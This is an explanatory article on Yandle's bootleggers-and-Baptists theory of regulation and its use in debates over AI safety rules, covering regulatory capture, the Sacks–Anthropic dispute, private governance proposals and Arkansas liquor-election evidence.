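# Bootleggers and Baptists coalitions in AI safety regulation

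## Yandle's theory of regulation and the parties in AI policy

A bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition is a set of groups that support the same regulation, some on moral grounds and others because they expect to profit from it. The American economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase in 1983, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptist churches campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competitors. In debates about AI regulation, people now apply the phrase to campaigners, large AI companies and sometimes national-security agencies that support the same safety measures. Some people use it as an accusation, while others think it describes how most laws pass.

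Yandle and Smith use both terms figuratively in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014). They define Baptists as people who join group action with "an avowed higher moral purpose or desire to serve the public interest". Bootleggers are people who take political action for economic gain, whether or not they break any law. The two groups form a coalition if they support the same rule, even if they never speak to each other.

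### What Yandle saw in government

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) begins with the puzzle of why regulators choose needlessly expensive rules. For example, they had told petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although one target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. Yandle had collected many such cases as an academic and took them for mistakes. He thought the country would save billions if economists could teach regulators a little supply and demand.

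In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a presidential body where he reviewed proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Trade Commission and other departments. He found that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics. More surprisingly, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that the council would get rid of them.

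Yandle returned to his university confused and came to suppose that regulators minimise their own costs. A simple rule that applies to everyone leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easy for inspectors to enforce. Regulators also avoid angering legislators whose districts contain affected industries and workers. Industry and labour want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully drafted rule can give them that protection while the public sees only its stated purpose. On this account, explaining the economics will not change an expensive rule, because the rule is a bargain that suits the people who made it.

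This is one economist's recollection of a short time in government, and it shows that such bargains occur but not how often. The Sunday-closing story is similarly informal. In his tribute in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), Yandle's former colleague Richard McKenzie traces it to talk that Yandle heard as a young man in Georgia.

### The theories behind it

For much of the twentieth century, most economists held a public-interest theory of regulation, in which governments step in to correct market failures such as monopoly or pollution. They believed, for example, that regulators kept electricity prices well below what a monopoly would charge. According to Chicago Booth's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation*, nobody had tested that belief before 1962. That year, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied electricity regulation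 and found no evidence that it lowered consumer prices, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022) recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*.

Results like this strengthened the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. An industry can do this by making rules stricter for rivals or weaker for everyone. In 1971, Stigler supplied a way to tell which of many competing groups would capture regulation, which the theory had lacked.

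The economist Sam Peltzman sets out Stigler's reasoning in an essay in Lancieri and colleagues. Consumers are numerous and each has little at stake in a given rule, so it makes sense for them not to learn about it. Producers have a great deal at stake, so they inform themselves. Because there are fewer of them, they can also more easily share the work of lobbying, financing campaigns and offering jobs to former officials. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for its benefit. Economists call such efforts rent-seeking, which means spending resources to gain income through government favour instead of through better products.

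Stigler overstated his case. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that Stigler's evidence did not rule out rival explanations, including the public-interest theory he was attacking. Peltzman objects that industries often resist new rules, as they resisted the consumer, labour and environmental laws of the last century, and gain influence over the agencies once those exist.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, had already explained why no group wins everything. If a rule moves $100 million a year to ten firms, each gets $10 million. Admitting ninety more firms would broaden the political support but cut each share to $1 million, and past some point the dilution outweighs the added support. Peltzman argues that the total is also limited, because a bigger transfer provokes more opposition, which the winners must spend more to quiet. Politicians therefore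 give even the strongest group less than it asks for.

Yandle offered his theory as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he argued that "it takes both" moral appeals and campaign contributions, since either alone rarely gets a rule adopted.

### How the two sides divide the work

Baptists give politicians a public justification for a law. A legislator can defend a Sunday-closing law as a measure against drunkenness but cannot easily defend it as a favour to bootleggers. Baptists also watch whether the authorities enforce the law, so the bootleggers do not have to. The bootleggers pay for the political effort, usually out of public view, with part of the profit they expect from the law.

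Baptists may be content with a broad principle in a regulation, whereas bootleggers look at the details. Yandle observes that a bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but never a ban on drinking it, because he wants fewer competitors and just as many drinkers. For the same reason, incumbents, the companies already established in a market, may accept a rule that is stricter for new plants than for old ones. They can gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

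None of this requires a conspiracy. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses*, an article on the 2014 book, lists four ways in which Yandle and Smith think the sides can relate:

- Covert: bootleggers use the language of Baptists to promote their own interest.
- Noncooperative: both groups pursue the same goal without working together, as with the Sunday laws.
- Cooperative: bootleggers support Baptist groups directly, for instance with money. (The economist J. F. Shogren has modelled such subsidies mathematically.)
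- Coordinated: political leaders assemble the coalition themselves. Yandle and Smith's example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. In their account President Obama adjusted the bill to win over health companies while he criticised them in public.

An outside broker can also bring the two sides together. *Bootleggers, Baptists and Televangelists*, a study of tobacco litigation that Yandle co-wrote, calls a political figure a "televangelist" if he or she arranges a bargain that would otherwise be too difficult because the two groups' aims conflict.

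### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

Yandle's main prediction is that rules with both moral and commercial backers will pass more often and last longer than rules with only one kind. They last because both groups defend them, and because the people who paid for the original bargain will not give it up easily. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, found the same pattern in deregulation. In *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), she reports that companies generally favour less regulation, yet coalitions often resist the repeal of particular rules.

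According to Yandle, new technology, population shifts, changes in the cost of labour or materials, and new information can turn a rule's beneficiaries against it. His example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Microwave and satellite transmission created business opportunities that the old regulation barred AT&T from pursuing, which made the monopoly less valuable to the company.

The theory also predicts that rules shaped by bootleggers will require a specified technology, exempt existing producers and set stricter terms for newcomers. Yandle's best-known case is a 1977 American rule that required scrubbers at new coal-fired power plants. A tax on the harm itself would be unlikely, since few firms lobby to pay more tax. Vague goals also help bootleggers, because they leave more of the details to be settled later.

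But joint support does not guarantee success. In his review of the 2014 book for the Independent Institute, Art Carden highlights its account of a coalition that failed. Brewers and bar owners in late nineteenth-century London disliked the Salvation Army because it preached against drink, and Methodists did because it drew away their members. Both groups worked against it through local government, but they lost after assaults on its marchers won it sympathy in the press.

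A harder problem is that the theory can fit almost anything. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) summarises Yandle and Smith as expecting some version of both groups wherever a social regulation can produce private gain. If a company that merely borrows moral language counts as a coalition, it is hard to imagine a commercially useful rule without one. The prediction is much stronger when the Baptists are a separate group with its own members and aims, as researchers found in Arkansas liquor elections. The theory also largely leaves out voters. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that the 1983 article does not mention them and that the 2014 book treats them mainly as dupes.

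The theory does not establish whether a rule is good. Yandle and Smith dislike most of the rules they describe, and they argue that such coalitions make society poorer by drawing effort into lobbying, but that claim needs separate evidence about costs and benefits. In the 1983 article, Yandle assumed only that a rule is worth its price to the people who campaigned for it. He did not assume that its value exceeds the total cost to winners, losers and regulators, but the theory does not show that it must fall short either. A food-safety law can protect the public and also hurt the competitors of the firm that lobbied for it.

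### The parties in AI policy

Safety advocates are the people and organisations that campaign for rules to reduce severe harm from AI, such as its use in building biological weapons or the loss of human control over advanced systems. They include non-profit groups like the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, along with many academic researchers. In Yandle's scheme they are the Baptists, who supply the public case for a rule and have reason to check that companies obey it. The label describes their stated purpose and does not imply that their judgement is sound or that they are indifferent to reward. Campaigners can gain influence, donations and standing from the attention a law brings. Carden wanted to hear more about people who seek status and power instead of money, and AI policy offers many opportunities to gain both.

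Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws define the group by computing power, revenue or both. These companies are most often cast as the bootleggers because the cost of complying with a rule may not rise in proportion to a company's size. If testing and reporting cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it, while one with $50 million spends 10 per cent. The large developer loses this advantage if the law exempts the smaller company, and may then prefer no rule. It may also seek preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject, either to replace many sets of requirements with one or to replace strict requirements with weak ones.

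Investors and smaller developers are in roughly the same position as the legal bar owner under the Sunday laws. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in young companies that would have to meet new requirements without a large legal department. Some smaller developers also release their models for anyone to download and modify, which makes it hard for them to answer for how others use them. Both groups' opposition to a rule is as financially motivated as an incumbent's support for it. They can also find Baptists among people who value open research or distrust concentrated corporate power. Dudley found that the winning moral arguments vary considerably from one administration to the next.

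Chip makers, most prominently Nvidia, sell the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. They benefit when more customers train more models, whoever those customers are. Their main dispute with government is over export controls, which restrict the sale of goods or technology to named countries. Controls on advanced chips reduce a chip maker's sales, but they may help an American AI developer by slowing a foreign competitor. Two companies in the same supply chain can therefore take opposite sides on the same rule.

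National-security agencies are the hardest party to classify in Yandle's scheme. They are part of the government that supplies regulation, and in the United States the Commerce Department administers the chip controls. But they also seek rules that deny capabilities to rival states or help them learn what new models can do. They can act as Baptists because national defence is a public purpose. In his closing chapter in Boudreaux and Meiners, Yandle describes "Baptist nationalists" whose patriotism gives political cover to industries that profit from trade protection. An agency can also act as a bootlegger, since a rule it recommends may increase its budget and authority. Yandle has applied that label to a governmental body, the European Union, over the Kyoto climate treaty.

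One party can fill both roles. Yandle and Smith write, "We are all at least a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist," in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*. The head of a frontier developer may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also expect a licensing law to keep out competitors. An outsider could not distinguish that person from someone who only pretends to worry, since both would support the law. A costly signal, meaning an act that someone without the motive would not take, would be better evidence of motive. An example is support for a rule that would cost the developer more than its rivals.

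## The case that commercial backing discredits AI safety rules

Some critics of AI regulation argue that if large AI companies stand to profit from a safety rule, the finished rule will serve those companies, whatever the campaigners intended. They therefore treat a company's endorsement as a reason to distrust a proposal, and think it hardly matters whether the company's leaders are sincere. Many of these critics are investors or work for free-market think tanks, and they would mostly prefer to rely on existing law or private bodies.

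### The licensing calls of 2023

The critics rely heavily on statements that AI companies made in 2023. In May, about six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. He recommended an agency that would license AI systems and could "take that license away", as Yandle recounts in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Altman also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

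Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, soon supported licensing too. Its president, Brad Smith, compared an AI licence to a driving licence, which people must earn by showing they can drive and can lose by driving recklessly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was too important not to regulate well. Google was less specific than the other two companies, although Yandle presents all three as united. It recommended regulation across several agencies and countries, but Yandle does not quote it asking for licences.

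Yandle leaves open whether Altman's appeal was altruistic, but argues that Altman could gain from licensing either way, because OpenAI would help set the standards everyone else had to meet. He compares the proposal to Elizabeth I's unsuccessful attempt to control what people printed by granting printing rights to a member of the printers' guild.

Yandle also dislikes the form AI regulation is taking. In the twentieth century, an agency typically studied a problem for years and then issued a lasting rule. AI regulators prefer continual discussion with companies and campaigners. They also use "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside officials. Yandle fears that competitors will learn each other's plans this way and stop competing, like members of a cartel. He thinks fixed limits would leave companies freer to compete, although he sees problems with those too. His worry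 is plausible, but he gives no example of an AI sandbox that has had this effect.

### Why Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known version of the argument in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. He applied Yandle's terms to the people calling for AI rules, describing the Baptists as "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers as "cynical operators". He argued that the bootleggers usually get the protection from competition they want, while the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. His main example was the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

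Andreessen thinks this happens even when the Baptists are right. If advanced AI really could help someone build a biological weapon, a law against that danger would, on his account, still shield large developers from competitors and might give the public little safety. Someone could therefore share the Baptists' fears and still oppose their law.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, reaches a similar conclusion in milder terms. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that some people in industry share their concerns, but it thinks the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the law directly. In its account, advocates teach legislators to see AI mainly as a source of danger, especially while the subject is new to them. Legislators then consider a narrower range of policies, and industry experts influence the details. Large companies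 already have the lobbyists and political contacts that founders of future companies lack.

R Street supports this argument with the general theory of capture but does not identify an AI law that has driven out competitors. Peltzman's work gives some reason to doubt that AI rules would have that result. Politicians rarely give even the strongest group everything it asks for, and advocates with their own aims can also bargain over the details.

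### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

These arguments depend on the idea of raising rivals' costs, which the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They contrasted it with predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out of business and hopes to recover the money later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if every rival survives. Applied to regulation, the process works as follows:

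1. A new rule imposes a cost on every company in a market.
2. The cost per sale rises more for small companies than for a large one. The small companies raise their prices, sell less or close.
3. Some of their customers turn to the large company. It can now sell more at its old price or charge more for the same quantity.
4. The large company gains if the additional profit exceeds its own cost of complying.

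We can also state the last condition per unit of output. Suppose the large company's average cost rises by *c*, and the price at which it can still sell its original quantity rises by *p*. If *p* is greater than *c*, the company earns at least *p* − *c* more on each unit.

In this example with invented figures, the same two developers as before have revenues of $10 billion and $50 million, but a rule now costs each of them $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of the large company's revenue and 20 per cent of the small one's. The large company recovers its $10 million if it can raise prices by 0.1 per cent without losing customers.

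Now suppose prices stay the same but the small company closes, and the large one keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. If it takes over all $50 million of the small company's sales, it earns another $15 million and ends up $5 million ahead. If it takes over only half, it earns $7.5 million and ends up $2.5 million worse off.

So a difference in size does not guarantee that the large company gains. It gains only if the small company was taking its customers or holding down its prices. Frontier developers compete largely with one another, and a $10 million cost would barely affect any of them. R Street reports that five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with another ten close behind. A rule that removed only much smaller companies would leave most of that competition in place.

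In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that a larger company would find it easier to meet additional rules. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) cites his remark in its criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some critics conclude that the law should rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that outside audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford, while liability grows with what a product does. The distinction is useful, but audit costs are not entirely fixed, since a developer with many advanced models would probably pay more than a developer with one.

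Licensing could restrict competition more than an audit does. Even if a newcomer and an established developer wait equally long for approval of their next model, the established developer can keep selling its existing models, while the newcomer has no income from AI until it gets a licence.

### Why AI may be easy to capture

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. He attributes this to the speed of innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and how much more those companies know than their regulators. He describes the harms and injustices that captured rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. He wants supporters of AI safety rules to be more cautious, though he does not infer that every such rule is bad.

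Metcalf defines capture as the use of economic or political power to enrich oneself unjustly through regulation. By that definition, a company that profits from a rule has not necessarily captured it. If a security requirement prevents serious attacks and also brings business to the company with the best security, a critic who calls this capture would still have to explain why the profit is unjust.

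In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) explains how regulatory capture could happen without much dishonesty. Regulators may lack technical experts, and even good experts may not know how companies use a system in practice, so regulators ask the companies. A company will tend to recommend its own procedures as best practice, which rivals with different technology or less money may struggle to copy. For example, a developer that already runs a particular safety test would lose little if the law required everyone to run it.

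Dickinson would rather let courts apply general laws on fraud, negligence and other wrongs to AI as cases arise. This avoids giving companies a new statute to shape. But courts mostly act after someone is harmed, and a developer might be unable to compensate the victims of a very large disaster. His proposal is therefore more convincing for defamation or consumer fraud than for the catastrophic risks that most concern safety advocates.

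R Street gives two reasons why AI companies would want to influence regulation. One is that they expect harsher rules if they stay out of the process. The other, which it considers more important, is that competition threatens their profits. It reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI models has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

A company that wants protection from competition may seek a costly rule that it could do without. A company that expects legislation anyway may support a moderate bill to avoid a stricter one, even if it would prefer no law. An outsider sees an endorsement in both cases. The fall in prices is evidence only of a motive, and it suggests that the companies had not yet gained much protection.

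### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, he described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also urged companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported both remarks the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was particularly critical of new laws in California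 and Colorado, and MeriTalk reports that he wanted federal preemption of what he saw as a patchwork of state rules.

Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei wrote that the company preferred a single national standard but had supported a California law because Congress was moving too slowly. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them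 were its customers.

The point about customers applies only to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models. Start-ups that train their own models may be its competitors, and Anthropic could benefit from a rule that burdened only them. The exemption is a better answer, because compliance costs cannot directly hurt exempt companies.

Sacks's second claim is also hard to support. To show that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation, he would need evidence that legislators would have done much less without the company. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures in a single year. One company could have influenced some important bills, but it is unlikely to be responsible for most of them.

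On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks said loss of control over AI and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", although he thought companies were exaggerating them. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the exchange approvingly. The disagreement is therefore partly about how large and how close the dangers are, which cannot be determined from Anthropic's commercial interests.

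The argument resumed in 2026. In July, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His critics suspected him of wanting to protect Anthropic's closed models from this competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI had signed a letter defending open-weight models, while Anthropic had not. Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models and might have gained from restrictions too, so companies with similar interests do not necessarily support the same policy.

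In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leading companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators. He also wanted the government to help, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to. Sacks answered in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI already led the industry and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post at length.

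A company that honestly feared AI might still fail this test, because if it slowed down alone, its rivals could overtake it and create the same danger. It would then have good reason to want a rule that applied to everyone. Sacks anticipated part of this objection by arguing that the two companies were too far ahead for others to matter. He also said that slowing down would be good business, since it would reduce their legal exposure and give customers more reliable products. If he is right about that, slowing down would not prove much about their sincerity either, because it would not be a sacrifice.

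### Paid advocates and the merits of a rule

Andreessen extends the charge from companies to advocates. He writes that people who receive a salary or grants to promote fear of AI, including employees of universities, think tanks and activist groups, are "probably" bootleggers. This makes his account very hard to falsify, because he can call unpaid advocates naive and paid ones bootleggers whether or not their evidence is good.

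Almost everyone who works full time on public policy receives a salary, including people who oppose AI regulation. Yandle's bootleggers expected to earn more because of the Sunday law, whereas a university researcher may earn the same whether or not a bill passes. Some advocates do have financial ties to AI companies, but any claim about those ties needs its own evidence.

Andreessen acknowledges that it is not enough to identify people and question their motives, and that readers should consider the arguments "on their merits". He argues that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it is a mistake to think it will decide to kill people. He also asks what observation could prove the pessimists wrong, and complains that they rarely answer. That is a reasonable question for anyone who predicts a catastrophe. But he then returns to motives and suggests that the pessimists want to seem important,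 need their salaries or belong to something like a cult.

His concession weakens the claim that commercial backing discredits a rule. Suppose two states pass identical laws requiring developers to secure their models against theft, and a large developer lobbied for only one of them. The laws would prevent the same thefts and cost the same amount. The developer's support does not change what the law requires, but it is a good reason to read the text more carefully, especially any clause that only large companies can easily meet.

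Sacks's critics have also turned the argument against him. Gizmodo agreed that regulatory capture was a real concern in AI, but mocked him for worrying about Anthropic's role in it and not his own.

### Private governance as an alternative

R Street prefers private governance, in which companies, insurers and voluntary associations make and enforce rules themselves. It expects these groups to understand particular AI systems better than a single regulator could. It also expects them to compete, so if one organisation certified unsafe models, developers and users would stop trusting it and switch to another. R Street thinks this competition would also make capture less likely. It points out that some insurers already offer policies for AI risks and that groups such as the Partnership on AI set voluntary standards.

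Competition works less well when the customer is the company being inspected. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid those agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. An AI developer might similarly choose a lenient certifier. Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, so they could not punish it by switching to a competitor.

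*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers a more detailed plan that tries to deal with this. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. The plan includes safeguards to stop the bodies from competing to be the most lenient.

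Ball's plan gives the state a much larger role than R Street's does, and the legal protection it offers participating companies could favour large ones. The most widely used models probably create the most opportunities for misuse, so their developers would gain the most from that protection. Product liability is also the form of discipline that Sacks and the Townhall columnist want to keep.

Private governance may depend on the threat of public regulation. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which argues for self-regulation, quotes law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies adopt voluntary rules partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". If legislators ruled out intervention, companies would lose some of their reason to follow strict voluntary rules.

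A recent proposal shows how hard it is to separate private governance from capture. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an AI version of FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and answers to a federal agency. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Sacks considers it a government regulator in disguise because it would approve models before their release. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

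Other people who worry about capture want more public regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises President Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, because they think the government has relied for too long on laws written for other industries. Such an agency would depend less on companies for information if it could hire enough specialists. Dickinson doubts that it could hire them, citing a 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that the government had a severe shortage of staff with AI expertise.

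## The case that mixed coalitions are how regulation normally passes

Someone can accept much of what the critics say about AI companies' interests and still reject their conclusion. If lasting regulation usually needs both moral and commercial support, finding both behind an AI safety rule shows only that the rule had a chance of passing. The critics' objection would also apply to good rules as well as bad ones. On this view, advocates who refused to back anything a company liked would spend most of their time on bills that fail.

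### Why campaigners and companies need each other

Yandle argued in 1999 that moral appeals alone or campaign money alone usually can't get a rule adopted. He thought bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions were everywhere once people knew to look for them, and called them "part of the glue that binds the body politic".

If regulation normally passes with support from both bootleggers and Baptists, we learn little about a rule's quality from knowing that it had both. The 1977 scrubber rule did. It covered every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned cleaner coal, so it protected high-sulphur coal producers in the eastern United States from cleaner western coal. Most environmental groups celebrated it anyway. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, also had environmental and commercial supporters, and it has a much better reputation.

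The argument is weaker if many rules pass without any help from companies. *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers?*, an article from the Cato Institute, accepts that campaigners sometimes win alone, although companies acting alone would probably do better. It also disputes Yandle and Smith's comparison of a moral appeal without financial backers to "a sailboat without a breeze". Campaigners can change public ideas long before a vote, and those ideas determine which laws legislators will consider. If AI safety rules often passed that way, commercial backing would be unusual and need explaining.

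### How private gain can fund a public benefit

Economists call something a "public good" if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and it is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. Mosquito control is an example. Each resident is tempted to let the neighbours pay for it, so a private company would collect too little money to provide enough. This is a standard argument for having the government provide it.

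The Cato article points out that the same problem affects politics. Like the consumers in Stigler's theory, each citizen has too little at stake to lobby for mosquito control. Legislators therefore hear too little about public goods and have reason to spend money on projects in their own districts instead. Companies that expect to profit can partly make up for this by lobbying. Military contractors, for example, lobby persistently for defence spending that protects people who never contacted a politician about it.

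Yandle describes a case in which private money supported conservation more directly. In the early 1990s, the American government restricted logging on millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser paid biologists to look for more owl habitat on land it didn't own. The restrictions reduced timber supply and raised prices, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81 per cent in a year, to $86.6 million.

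AI safety can be a public good too. Suppose a rule would be worth $10 to each of 10 million people, or $100 million in total (these figures are invented). Few of them would spend even an afternoon campaigning for it. A company that expects to earn $5 million from the rule could spend $1 million on lobbying and, if the rule passed, still gain $4 million. All 10 million people would benefit as well.

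Suppose instead that the rule would cost each person $10. The company still expects to earn $5 million, so it would lobby just as hard. The public-goods argument therefore explains why a company might sponsor a good rule, but the company's support is not evidence that the rule is good.

The Cato article argues that campaigners win more environmental policy with commercial allies than they could alone, but that the policies cost more and achieve less than they should. Military lobbying has also led Congress to buy weapons that the armed forces did not want. The article concludes that nobody can determine in advance whether such coalitions will give the public more defence or a cleaner environment.

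### Liquor elections in Arkansas

*Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* (2021), by the economist Jeremy Horpedahl, examines Arkansas counties that ban alcohol sales (dry counties). Yandle's labels are almost literally true there. Churches usually oppose legalisation, and so do liquor stores in neighbouring counties, which would face new competitors. Campaign committees must disclose their finances to the state, so Horpedahl could see who paid for each campaign. He used news reports and church newsletters to find out what religious groups contributed besides money.

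Arkansas residents who want a vote on legalising alcohol sales in their county must collect signatures from 38 per cent of its registered voters, or 3,800 in a county with 10,000. Turnout is rarely above half, so 2,501 votes would usually be enough to win, and the people who signed could win the election by themselves. Opponents therefore need to stop the petition before it reaches the ballot, and they often try to do so by challenging signatures in court. Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight*, counts at least 21 attempts to legalise sales since 1993. Only ten collected enough signatures, and all ten won the vote.

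Sharp County had two such attempts four years apart. Horpedahl compares them in an article for the Cato Institute.

| | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Church-backed committee | Raised about $18,000 | Raised about $11,000 |
| Liquor-trade committee | Raised about $56,000 | Did not exist |
| Main expense | Legal fees (94.5 per cent of both budgets combined) | Advertising (over three-quarters of the budget); nothing on legal fees |
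| Outcome | Courts rejected enough signatures to keep the measure off the ballot | Voters legalised alcohol sales |

The two committees in 2008 filed separate lawsuits, and the church group was unhappy when the courts merged them. One of its members told a newspaper that taking money from alcohol interests was "always out of the question".

Other counties followed a similar pattern. Petitions failed in seven counties in 2014 and 2016, and in nearly all of them an identifiable liquor-trade group opposed legalisation. In Faulkner County, liquor stores spent $280,000 opposing it, but the local newspaper interviewed the president of a Baptist college as the voice of the opposition and did not mention the stores' spending.

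By contrast, 11 counties legalised sales between 2006 and 2020, and only Saline County did so against a large liquor-trade committee. That committee raised $157,500, while supporters of legalisation raised over $700,000, mostly from Walmart. Commercial money can also defeat a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition.

These comparisons show that liquor money and successful opposition usually went together. They cannot show how much of the success the money caused, because the stores chose where to spend and may have chosen campaigns they expected to win. Horpedahl does not know why the stores stayed out of Sharp County in 2012, but if they did so because the new petition looked too strong, its strength would explain both their absence and the result.

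The two Sharp County campaigns also used different tactics. The churches might have done better in 2012 if they had spent their $11,000 on a lawyer. They may have lacked the liquor trade's knowledge of how to fight a petition as much as its money.

Geography could provide a better test. Some dry counties have only dry neighbours, so no liquor store owner is close enough to have a stake in a petition there. A store's location does not depend on the strength of a later petition, so comparing these counties with other dry counties would be somewhat closer to an experiment. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a county surrounded by dry counties may also be more religious.

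Horpedahl's study supports one half of Yandle's claim better than the other. Churches without commercial allies usually lost, but religious groups helped in almost every campaign that liquor stores paid for, so his records contain little evidence of what the stores could have achieved alone.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to AI, because the Arkansas coalitions defended an existing ban, whereas safety advocates mostly want new laws. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, a post about the defeat of a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, argues that blocking a bill takes a very different coalition from passing one. Opponents can each object for their own reasons, but a bill's supporters have to agree on its text. Horpedahl's evidence also concerns who wins, so it doesn't show whether a county is better off dry.

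### What would prove capture

The critics' argument often moves from the fact that a company would like a rule to the claim that the company has captured it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars make this leap far too easily. They define capture as industry intentionally and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

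1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A rule that matches an industry's wishes is not enough to show that the industry captured the regulator. A company may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake or as a by-product of a policy that serves the public. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. They compare motive to an argument between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him on that evidence.

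A rule that protects existing firms can also have much wider support. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies available for broadcasting. Later writers attributed the decision to existing broadcasters who wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes research by Moss and Jonathan Decker that found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and preserved the quality of existing broadcasts.

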